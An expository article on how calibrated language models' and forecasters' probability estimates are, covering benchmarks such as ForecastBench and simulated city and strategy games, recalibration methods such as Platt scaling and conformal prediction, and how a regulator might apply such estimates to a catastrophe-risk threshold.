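Researchers commonly measure a language model's confidence in an answer in one of three ways. The first uses the probabilities that the model calculates for every possible next token before producing each one. To find out how confident the model is that the Loire is the longest river in France, a researcher can ask it which river is longest and read off the probability of "Loire". But this is the probability of one wording, so answers that begin "The Loire" or "It's the Loire" count separately. Some companies also don't make these probabilities available.

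The researcher can instead ask the question 20 times and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of them are "the Loire", the estimate is 70%. This method works with any model that chooses its words partly at random, but if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the estimate for that answer is 100%. Twenty answers also can't yield a probability between 0 and 5%.

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for a number. This method can be used for any question, including one about a disaster that has never happened, and most of the studies below use it. However, the model generates the number as text, and that number may not match its token probabilities or how often its answers agree when it is asked repeatedly.

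### An average that hides the tail

Researchers usually summarize a model's calibration as its expected calibration error. They sort the N forecasts into groups by stated probability, often ten groups of equal width, and calculate

Expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) |fₖ − pₖ|

where nₖ is the number of forecasts in group k, pₖ their average stated probability and fₖ the observed frequency. The rain forecaster in the first section has an error of 0.03, because 30 of the 100 forecasts were 10 percentage points too high.

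Each group of forecasts counts in proportion to its size, so a small group can be badly wrong without affecting the total much. Here is an invented record of 10,000 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5,000 | 3,450 | 69% | 0.0050 |
| 30% | 4,900 | 1,519 | 31% | 0.0049 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0.0005 |

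The events in the last row are 50 times as common as forecast, yet the total is 0.0104, or about one percentage point, which most people would call excellent. Correcting that row completely would only reduce the total to 0.0099.

Grouping forecasts into wide ranges can hide errors that cancel out. If 5 of 100 forecasts of 1% come true, and so do 5 of 100 forecasts of 9%, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 5%. With ten groups of equal width, all 200 forecasts would fall into the 0–10% group and add nothing to the measured calibration error.

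For language models, the "event" is usually that the model's own answer is correct. A low expected calibration error therefore shows that the model's confidence in its answers matches its success rate on average, on that test. Its forecasts of accidents may still be poorly calibrated.

### Unfamiliar questions

Researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that large pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a familiar format. But OpenAI reported in 2023 that the later training that turned GPT-4 into an assistant made its calibration worse.

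In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tested how well calibration carries over to new material. They trained two fairly small models on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. One version of each model was rewarded only for correct answers. Another was also rewarded for giving accurate probabilities of success, both before working on the problem and after answering. They tested the models on new problems from the same collection and on three other question sets: GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (general trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that models often get wrong). The table gives the larger model's expected calibration error.

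| Test | Correct answers | Before this training | Trained for correctness only | Trained for calibration too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82% | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 58% | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

The second column is for the version trained for calibration, but the version trained only for correctness got similar shares right. The correctness-only version's errors imply that its average stated confidence was about 99% on all four tests, although its success rate fell from 83% on the easiest to 5% on the hardest.

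Training for calibration helped everywhere. The benefit carried over almost completely to the science questions but only partly to SimpleQA, where the model's average confidence was still around 45%, about nine times its success rate.

A developer could not have predicted this from the mathematics results. Finlay and colleagues also trained a version of the smaller model with the targets for its two confidence estimates swapped. Its error on mathematics was 0.024, slightly better than the standard version's 0.028, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.529, compared with 0.296 for the standard version. Two models that look similarly well calibrated on familiar questions can therefore differ greatly on unfamiliar ones.

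These models are much weaker than the leading ones, whose errors may differ in size. The mathematics figures also look slightly better than they should, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test to choose which stage of training to report.

### Guessing is not the same as miscalibration

Evidence on the leading models comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI systems. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

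Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium reasoning effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (at high effort) had the lowest rate on the test, 4%.

A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less when it doesn't know the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, answering 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it didn't get right that it answered wrong, is therefore about 57%. The rate for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is 8%.

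A high hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives each answer a 90% chance of being right, and gets 90 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100%, because it answered the other ten wrongly instead of declining any of them. A model could also achieve a low rate by being underconfident and declining questions it would usually get right. The rate depends on when a model chooses to answer, while calibration is the accuracy of the probabilities it gives. Someone who sees only the answers, without probabilities, may care more about how often the model guesses than about its calibration.

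### Forecasts of real events

Questions about the future are a better comparison with risk estimates because their answers can't be looked up. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes 500 such questions in each round. Half come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters'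 median on the market questions.

A test found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), but this does not show that they were equally accurate. The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024 and relied on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer forecasts of different questions.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, gave this problem more weight. It objected that the human forecasts came from people who worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters rely on discussion and updating. It also argued that many of the questions were routine, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that the AI systems might be copying the market prices in their prompts, since one earlier model's forecasts had a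 correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but other evidence supports its doubts. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a roundup of such comparisons, professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on the platform Metaculus.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) investigated the copying objection. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price in the prompt, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. ForecastBench converts accuracy to an index where higher scores are better and a constant forecast of 50% scores about 50.

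| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so the comparison with Cassi's system is fair in that respect. But most of the ordinary models' accuracy on these questions came from those prices, and an unprecedented catastrophe is unlikely to have an informative market price for a model to copy.

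ForecastBench also provides little evidence about small probabilities, because each question resolves only once and the index is based on the Brier score, which barely changes when a very small probability is off by a large factor.

### Cities replayed a thousand times

One way around this is to forecast events in a simulated world, which researchers can run many times from the same starting point. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026) tested the same 24 language models on two games and an epidemic simulation.

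The test on rare events used Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. Fifteen cities ran with no human player, and each was paused after 20 and 30 game years. A written report described the city at each pause, its history and its past disasters. The language models read the report and gave probabilities for 25 events, such as disasters or population changes, within the next 3, 5, 7 and 10 game years.

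Lee and colleagues then ran each paused city 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a plane crashed in 15 of the runs, they took the true probability of a crash to be 1.5%. That estimate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. This is far better than the single outcome the real world provides, but still rough for the rarest events. If something happened in none of the runs, its probability could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three.

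Of the 3,000 questions, 940 concerned events with a true probability above zero and no higher than 5%. For these, the score was the log score in excess of what the true probability q would have earned. For a forecast f, this is

Excess bits = q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − f)]

If q is 1.5%, the excess log loss is 0.025 bits for a forecast of 5%, 0.42 bits for 30% and 0.039 bits for 0.1%. The excess Brier score is (f − q)², which is about six times as large for the 5% forecast as for the 0.1% forecast, although the 0.1% forecast is wrong by a factor of 15 and the 5% forecast by a factor of only about 3.

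The strategy game was FreeCiv, in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. Lee and colleagues paused eight games at turn 60, replayed each 1,000 times, and asked about events such as wars, conquests and inventions up to turn 210.

| Rare events only | City simulator | Strategy game |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 940 | 300 |
| Average true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Models' average forecasts | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
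| Models that beat a base rate from other worlds | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Models that beat a constant 5% | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In the city simulator, every model on average overestimated the probability of rare events, by a factor of 3 to 20. More capable models overestimated less, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between capability and average forecast. On the questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, 23 of the 24 models beat a constant forecast of 50% and 17 beat the base rate, so most models' forecasts contained some information about the cities.

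In the strategy game, the models that did best on rare events were mostly those that gave low probabilities to everything, which made them less accurate on more likely events. Across all the models, forecasts for the more likely events had a correlation of only 0.19 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.47 for the base rate from other games.

### How much of the overestimate is real

The constant forecast of 5% had an unfair advantage, because whoever chose it knew that no true probability in the set was higher. Choosing questions by their true probability can also make even a calibrated forecaster appear to overestimate.

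Suppose 100 questions look the same in the written report, but half have a true probability of 1% and half have 9%, because of details the report leaves out. A calibrated forecaster gives 5% to all of them. If a tester then keeps only the questions with true probabilities of at most 5%, the forecasts are five times the true probability of 1%. The models likewise saw only part of the simulator's saved state, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the missing information may account for some of the measured error.

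Still, this is unlikely to explain the whole error. The same selection affected the base rate, which used even less information about each city, yet eight language models did worse than the base rate. The language models also fail to use some of the information they have. When Lee and colleagues gave only the facts in the report to Starsim, a standard set of epidemic equations, its forecasts beat those of 17 of the 24 language models.

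Lee and colleagues note that the size of the overestimate also depends on details of the prompt. They put 50 questions in each prompt and told the models they would be scored with the Brier score. They also set each model to its lowest reasoning level where they could, so the results describe fairly quick answers. A model that worked through each question separately might do better.

A regulator would also want a model to revise its estimate sensibly after a warning sign. In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues revealed one fact about the next 30 turns, such as the outbreak of a war, and asked the models for new probabilities. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the changes were often the wrong size, so on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

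### Epidemics that stop growing

The size of a disaster can matter as much as whether it happens. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger asked models to forecast quantities by giving five percentiles. The outcome should exceed the 90th percentile, for instance, only 10% of the time.

Researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced them. The language models saw only the growth phase, as a list of unlabeled numbers. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the numbers grew linearly before a similar drop, more capable models made better forecasts, with a correlation of +0.61.

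More capable models were better at recognizing exponential growth, and they extended it further. Their 90th percentiles rose with the extrapolated curve while their 10th percentiles barely moved, so when growth stopped, the 90th percentiles were far too high. In one real case, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices for Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s. Its output included the possibility that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

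Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in measles records from American states between 1928 and 1962. More capable models were better at forecasting cases two weeks ahead (a correlation of +0.64) but worse at 20 weeks (−0.41). Adding a sentence explaining that the numbers tracked a communicable disease weakened the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 among models tested with and without it. Naming the country and start date reversed the pattern for COVID-19, but identifying the data made no difference for hyperinflation.

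Yes-or-no questions could hide the problem. In long-range forecasts of the strategy game, more capable models had better Brier scores on these questions but worse percentile forecasts.

The November study seems to contradict this. Using the same 1,339 measles seasons, Lee and colleagues found that the models' upper percentiles were too low. At 20 weeks, case counts exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time, when they should have done so at most 25%.

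Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Suppose a model's 75th percentile is slightly too low in eight outbreaks out of ten and a thousand times too high in the other two. The outcome exceeds that percentile 80% of the time, but the two overestimates account for nearly all of the error. The November figure also averages over all the models, while the May correlations compare more capable models with less capable ones. A general correction, such as raising every upper percentile, would help in most seasons but make the worst errors larger.

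### Overconfident about answers, too high on rare events

Language models are overconfident about their answers but give rare events probabilities that aren't extreme enough. This may seem odd because overconfidence usually means giving probabilities that are too extreme.

Overconfidence on hard questions and overestimation of rare disasters can have the same cause. A model might give about 90% to whatever seems most likely, however strong the evidence is. On hard factual questions where its answers are right 60% of the time, it would be overconfident. For a disaster with a true probability of 1.5%, it would give 90% to nothing happening, which is underconfident, and the remaining 10% to the disaster, which is almost seven times the true probability. Psychologists have long observed a similar pattern in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

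The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The model that Finlay and colleagues trained only for correctness stayed about 99% confident as its success rate fell from 83% to 5%, and forecasts in the strategy game barely followed the true probabilities. The habit of using round numbers such as 5% and 10% may also contribute. Members of the public likewise gave far higher estimates of extinction risk as percentages than in the form "1 in X".

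A model that rarely gives a probability below 1% would put nearly every plant over a limit of 1 in 10,000. Its forecasts therefore couldn't separate the dangerous plants from the safe ones, even if overestimates seem like the safer mistake. A model may also give a rare accident a probability that is far too low if it is confident in a mistaken belief that the accident is impossible.

Simulations could test much smaller probabilities than Lee and colleagues tested. One ten-year run of a city takes about 0.11 seconds, so 300,000 runs would take about nine hours on one processor core. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance per run would occur about 30 times. Such a test could show whether a language model can use very small probabilities sensibly, though only for disasters that the game's programmers thought to include.

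## Recalibration methods and their reach

If a forecaster's errors follow a pattern, someone else can correct them. The language models in the city simulator overestimated rare events by a factor of 3 to 20, so an obvious response is to lower their estimates. Recalibration does this with a rule fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. The rule changes only the numbers, so anyone can apply it to forecasts from people, engineering models or language models without knowing how they were made. But fitting the rule requires past forecasts that resemble the new ones and have known outcomes.

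### Counting outcomes

The simplest method, histogram binning, replaces a stated probability with how often events happened after similar forecasts. The analyst sorts past forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and counts how often the events in each bin happened. In the first section's example, it rained only 30% of the time when the forecaster gave a 40% chance, so the analyst would change that forecaster's next 40% forecast to 30%.

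Binning requires no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it needs many outcomes in every bin. With 1,000 past forecasts in the lowest bin, the smallest corrected probability above zero is 1 in 1,000. Every forecast in that bin also gets the same corrected probability, whether it was originally 1 in a million or 9%.

Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data. It finds the correction rule with the best Brier score on past forecasts among those that never assign a lower corrected probability to a higher stated one. Suppose a forecaster made equally many forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the events happened 5%, 16%, 12% and 38% of the time. Correcting 20% to 16% and 30% to 12% would violate this ordering, so the method merges those two groups and corrects both to 14%.

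Isotonic regression changes the lowest forecasts to exactly zero if no events followed them. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by keeping the corrected values between 1% and 99%. This does little harm in that study, where the forecasts are about whether a language model's answers are correct. But with a floor of 1%, no plant could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000.

### A straight line on log-odds

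With less data, an analyst can assume a shape for the errors and fit only one or two numbers. The usual choice is a straight line on the log-odds scale. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 40% has −0.41 and 1 in 1,000 has −6.9. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, write the corrected probability p′ in a form equivalent to

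ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = a + b ln[p/(1 − p)]

This is a form of Platt scaling. The intercept a moves all the forecasts up or down. If a is zero, a slope b above 1 pushes them away from 50%, and a slope between 0 and 1 pulls them towards it. The analyst picks the values of a and b that give the best log score on past outcomes.

Temperature scaling adjusts a language model's probabilities for a question with several possible answers. The model calculates a score zᵢ for each answer, and the corrected probability of answer i is

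pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ)

A temperature τ above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and one below 1 concentrates it. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. With only two possible answers, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with an intercept of zero and a slope of 1/τ.

The table shows what happens to four forecasts when the slope is a half or 2 and the intercept is zero.

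| Stated probability | Log-odds halved | Log-odds doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 31% |
| 10% | 25% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 million |

At a stated probability of 40%, the two corrections differ by 14 percentage points, and a few hundred resolved questions could show which is better. At 1 in 1,000, they differ by a factor of about 30,000. If all the resolved questions had stated probabilities between 20% and 80%, they provide no evidence that the line stays straight down to 1 in 1,000. The corrected probability of a catastrophe then depends on the assumed shape of the line rather than on data about similar forecasts.

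Even the name of the method doesn't settle the shape. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, also use Platt scaling, but their line starts from the stated probability instead of its log-odds:

ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = Ap + B

If A is 6 and B is −3, a forecast of 40% becomes 35%, close to the 31% in the table. But every forecast near zero becomes about 4.7%, whether it was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

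Small errors in the slope also matter in the tail. Suppose an analyst fits the log-odds version to 1,000 questions with probabilities spread evenly between 20% and 80%, and finds a slope of exactly 1, so no correction seems necessary. The slope has a standard error of about 0.095, so even if the line really is straight, the 95% range for a stated probability of 1 in 1,000 runs from about 1 in 270 to 1 in 3,700. For a stated 1 in a million, the range is 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 13 million.

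In a study of ice hockey, Guthrie and Franck estimated the probability that a set of home-win forecasts was calibrated, then looked for the boldest version that was still likely to be calibrated. Relaxing the required probability from 99% to 95% widened the range of forecasts from 26–78% to 10–91%. This roughly doubles the slope in log odds, so the same change would turn a forecast of 1 in 1,000 into about 1 in a million.

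### Extremizing a crowd's forecast

Averages of people's forecasts often need a slope above 1, which moves them closer to 0 or 100%. Forecasting researchers call this extremizing. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons why it helps. The first is that random errors are lopsided near the extremes. If the best forecast is 99%, an error can raise a person's answer by at most one percentage point but can lower it by much more, so the average ends up too low. The second is that people who know they lack some information keep their forecasts closer to 50%. Taking the median avoids the first problem but not the second.

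Suppose three people start at 50%, and each learns a different, independent fact that moves them to 60%, or odds of 1.5. Someone who knew all three facts would have odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4, which is a probability of 77%. The average of their three forecasts is 60%, and a slope of 3 on the log-odds corrects it exactly.

Extremizing usually moves a forecast away from 50%, which is the wrong starting point for rare events. Suppose an accident has a base rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, and three people with different pieces of worrying evidence each say 1 in 500. Each piece roughly doubles the odds, so together they support a probability of about 1 in 125. Extremizing away from 50% with a slope of 3 gives 1 in 124 million, almost a million times lower. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends defining extremizing as a move away from the base rate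 instead. On several public data sets, its method made the average forecast less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases. But an unprecedented catastrophe has no agreed base rate to use.

Extremizing also assumes that the forecasters know different things. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that disagreement among pooled models does not reveal the errors they all share. If three language models estimate 1 in 500 because they learned from the same article, extremizing with a slope of 3 counts that article three times.

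The best recalibration slope differs between forecasters. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, report earlier findings that groups of experts need less extremizing than other groups. They also calculated, after the fact, the best slopes for two economists' forecasts of the same inflation figure. These were 0.62 and 3.91, although slopes based on a single outcome mostly reflect luck.

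Two recent studies applied the same fixed slope, √3 or about 1.73, to language models' forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that corrections of this kind significantly improved accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the correction slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. That is a change of less than 2% in the average score, but the same correction would lower a forecast of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 157,000, a factor of more than 150.

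### Better numbers, same knowledge

Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning usually add little to discrimination, the ability to tell events from non-events, because they use only each case's stated probability. Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps forecasts in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression also keeps the order, except that it can create ties, which can change the AUROC slightly. Histogram binning can reverse the order of two bins if events were less frequent in the higher one.

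Hayes and colleagues built Pinocchio, a fairly small model that reads a question and another language model's answer, then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. They trained it on about 32,000 answers from seven models and compared its estimates with the confidence that models stated themselves. The table gives results for 1,953 new answers.

| Source of the probability | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
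|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.299 | 0.610 | 0.326 |
| The same, after Platt scaling | 0.034 | 0.610 | 0.232 |
| The same, after isotonic regression | 0.009 | 0.644 | 0.231 |
| Pinocchio | 0.107 | 0.863 | 0.164 |

After isotonic regression, stated confidence is more than ten times better calibrated than Pinocchio, but its Brier score is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Pinocchio distinguishes right answers from wrong ones much better, and recalibration could improve its probabilities further.

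When the original forecasts contain little information, recalibration can reduce them to the base rate. In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) describes this with histogram binning and with kernel regression, which averages past outcomes and gives more weight to those with similar forecasts. The task was to decide whether to trust a language model's commands to other software. When the penalty for a mistake was moderate or high, the forecasts from both methods favored rejecting every command.

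In a later test on similar commands, binning and kernel regression both had a calibration error of 0.02. Estimators based on the language model's internal activations had larger errors, 0.03 to 0.07, but led to better decisions. They scored 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the other two methods, on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (perfect).

### Rules that meet new questions

A correction that reduces calibration error on one set of questions can increase it on another. Dai and colleagues fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to forecasts that the language model Qwen3-32B made on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, a prediction market. On later questions from the same sites, Platt scaling reduced the model's calibration error from 0.111 to 0.079, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.040. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, the same fitted corrections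 raised the error from 0.097 to 0.148 with Platt scaling and to 0.141 with isotonic regression.

Dai and colleagues did better with a small language model that reads the question as well as the forecast, so it can correct two 20% forecasts differently. They trained it on outcomes and human forecasts. It reduced the error on Kalshi to 0.059, though AUROC rose only from 0.651 to 0.658.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that temperatures also transfer unreliably. Its alternative, CALM, changes the language model itself in two linked steps. One trains the model to answer correctly. The other adjusts temperatures and shifts for individual tokens so that the model spreads its probability more evenly on a separate set of questions. The training step is meant to stop this spreading before it damages the model's answers. The table gives the expected calibration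 error on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature fitted to similar questions | Temperature fitted to other material | CALM trained on other material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

Temperature scaling worsened calibration for two of the four models when the temperature was fitted to other material. CALM improved calibration for all four, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. When Jin and colleagues fitted the temperature to similar questions, ordinary temperature scaling beat CALM on every model.

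CALM also assumes that models are overconfident. They often are when answering factual questions, but spreading probability more evenly is the wrong correction for a rare event that a model already overestimates. A temperature of 2, for example, raises a probability of 0.1% to 3%. A model that is overconfident in its factual answers and also overestimates rare disasters needs opposite corrections for the two kinds of question.

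Recalibrating on a few outcomes from the new setting can remove much of the calibration error. Hayes and colleagues trained versions of Pinocchio without certain subjects, then tested them on those subjects and found a calibration error of 0.271. Fitting Platt scaling to about 100 answers from those subjects reduced the error to 0.050, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.080. But the versions were also worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in those subjects, and recalibration did not fix this.

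A hundred graded answers are easy to collect, but there are no positive examples of a catastrophe that has never happened. A hundred years without one support an upper bound no lower than about 3% on its annual probability.

### Many groups at once

Multicalibration is stricter than ordinary calibration because it requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups can overlap. A typical algorithm looks for a group in which forecasts of a given size are too high or too low on average, shifts those forecasts by the size of the error, and repeats until no error exceeds a set tolerance. If the affected forecasts are a share w of the total and their average error is g, the shift lowers the Brier score by wg². The score can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

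Multicalibration can improve discrimination more than the simpler rules can, because it corrects different groups differently. But its tolerance matters greatly for rare events. In the register of 100,000 plants, those with the faulty design fail at a rate of 1 in 100, while the pooled forecast is 6 in 100,000. The error is just under one percentage point, so an algorithm with a tolerance of one percentage point would accept the forecast, even though it is about 170 times too low for those plants.

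A smaller tolerance requires more outcomes in every group. Someone also has to list the groups, and 20 yes-or-no features define about a million combinations. The method assumes that new cases come from groups with enough past outcomes, but a plant of an entirely new design belongs to a group with no past outcomes.

If only the mix of cases has changed, an analyst can reweight the record. Each past case gets a weight equal to its type's share of the new cases divided by that type's share of the record. Suppose a record covers 900 plants on rock, of which 9 failed, and 100 on soft ground, of which 10 failed. The overall failure rate is 1.9%. If half of the new plants will stand on soft ground, each plant on rock gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 and each plant on soft ground gets 0.5/0.1. The weighted failure rate is 5.5%.

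Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few cases count for much more than the rest. By a standard formula, these 1,000 weighted records give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones. The method also assumes that each type of plant fails as often as before and that every type appears in the record. If the new plants stand on permafrost and no earlier plant did, calculating their weight requires dividing by zero. If a new kind of cyberattack makes all plants less safe, the estimate will be too low even if the weights are exactly right.

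### Ranges instead of probabilities

Conformal prediction puts a range around a forecast and promises how often the range will contain the outcome. The forecaster makes predictions for past cases that played no part in training, then sorts the errors by size. With 99 past errors, the margin for a 90% range is the 90th smallest. In general, for n errors and an accepted miss rate of α, the margin is the error in position

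(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when the old and new errors are ranked by size, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the margin. This holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model produces wide ranges.

For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 past cases. With fewer, the error needed to set the range lies beyond the end of the list, so the range has no limit. For a yes-or-no event, the prediction then includes both "yes" and "no". Like calibration, the guaranteed miss rate is an average over many cases, so it doesn't apply to each plant separately.

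An unprecedented event violates exchangeability because it differs in kind from all earlier cases and so can't be treated as a draw from the same set. Researchers who know how conditions have changed can relax the assumption by reweighting past cases. Adaptive methods widen the predicted range after each miss, so they help little if the first miss is the catastrophe.

Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reaching the Tail*, tested how well conformal prediction works with few rare events. The model forecast a published index of the probability that the American economy is in recession. It was trained on 635 months before 2020 and tested on 65 months from 2020 onwards, which included the pandemic. An adaptive method was set to 90% coverage, meaning that its ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time. For forecasts six months ahead, the ranges contained it only 67.8% of the time.

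The calibration period contained too few large errors. Its 90th percentile error was 3 percentage points, compared with 27 in the test period. Calibrating recession months separately from other months, a common remedy for rare events, reduced coverage to 61.0%, because the ranges for ordinary months were then set without the large errors made during recessions.

Aadithiyan improved coverage to 81.4% by choosing the calibration months with the most extreme errors, but this made the ranges three times as wide. These figures used errors from the model's training months, and such errors tend to be too small. With errors from months the model had not seen, coverage was about 85% without this selection and 97% with it. Neither figure differs clearly from 90%, because the test covers only about 60 months. The method also can't select an error larger than any in the record.

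High coverage can also be useless if the ranges are too wide. When Aadithiyan applied the same methods to a simpler statistical model, coverage reached about 97% or more, but the ranges were 40 to 335 times wider than the whole span of values the index took.

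## Using calibrated credences in a risk threshold

A regulator has to turn assessors' estimates into a decision. Suppose three teams with equally good records estimate the yearly probability of a catastrophe at one plant. The optimistic team says 1 in 100,000, the middle team 1 in 20,000 and the pessimistic team 1 in 500. If the rule requires a risk below 1 in 10,000, whether the plant passes depends on how the regulator writes the rule.

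### Four ways to write the rule

In the simplest version, the regulator accepts a point estimate from a forecaster with a good record. The result then depends on which team the regulator asks or, if it asks all three, on how it combines their estimates. The median is 1 in 20,000, which passes. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three estimates, is exactly at the limit. The ordinary average is about 1 in 1,460, roughly seven times the limit.

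If the regulator thinks each team is equally likely to be right, the average is the regulator's own credence in a catastrophe. The pessimistic estimate accounts for nearly all of that average. With unequal weights, the average still exceeds the limit unless the regulator gives the pessimistic team less than about a 3.6% chance of being right. If the regulator starts from equal weights, the average would fall to the limit only after about 1,300 years without a catastrophe.

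The rule could instead require a stated level of confidence, such as 95%, that the yearly probability is below 1 in 10,000. If the regulator weights the estimates equally, it is only 67% confident, so the plant fails. Such confidence is easier to check against past claims than a tiny probability is, but the rule ignores how far the risk might exceed the limit. If the regulator gives the pessimists a 4% chance of being right, the plant passes. It would still pass if their estimate were 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 500, even though the average would then be about 80 times the limit.

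A regulator who doesn't want to assign weights to the estimates can keep the whole range, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500, and adopt a rule for acting on it. The regulator could be cautious and refuse the permit if any credible estimate is above the limit, or be lenient and grant it if any is below.

The fourth version requires the operator to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the plant is safe, for outsiders to examine. They would ask why the estimates differ. Perhaps the pessimists think a flood high enough to disable every pump happens about once in 500 years, while the other teams think the sea wall would hold. A survey of old flood deposits could help settle this. If the survey suggests that the wall would hold, and such surveys are right 90% of the time, the average falls only to 1.3 in 10,000. If they are right 95% of the time, it falls to 0.8 in 10,000 and the plant passes.

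| Version of the rule | Result for the three estimates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, median | 1 in 20,000 | Permit |
| Point estimate, average | 1 in 1,460 | Refuse |
| 95% confidence in the limit | 67% confidence | Refuse |
| Range, cautious rule | Highest is 1 in 500 | Refuse |
| Range, lenient rule | Lowest is 1 in 100,000 | Permit |
| Examined safety case | Depends on the flood survey | Open |

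### The costs of a wrong decision

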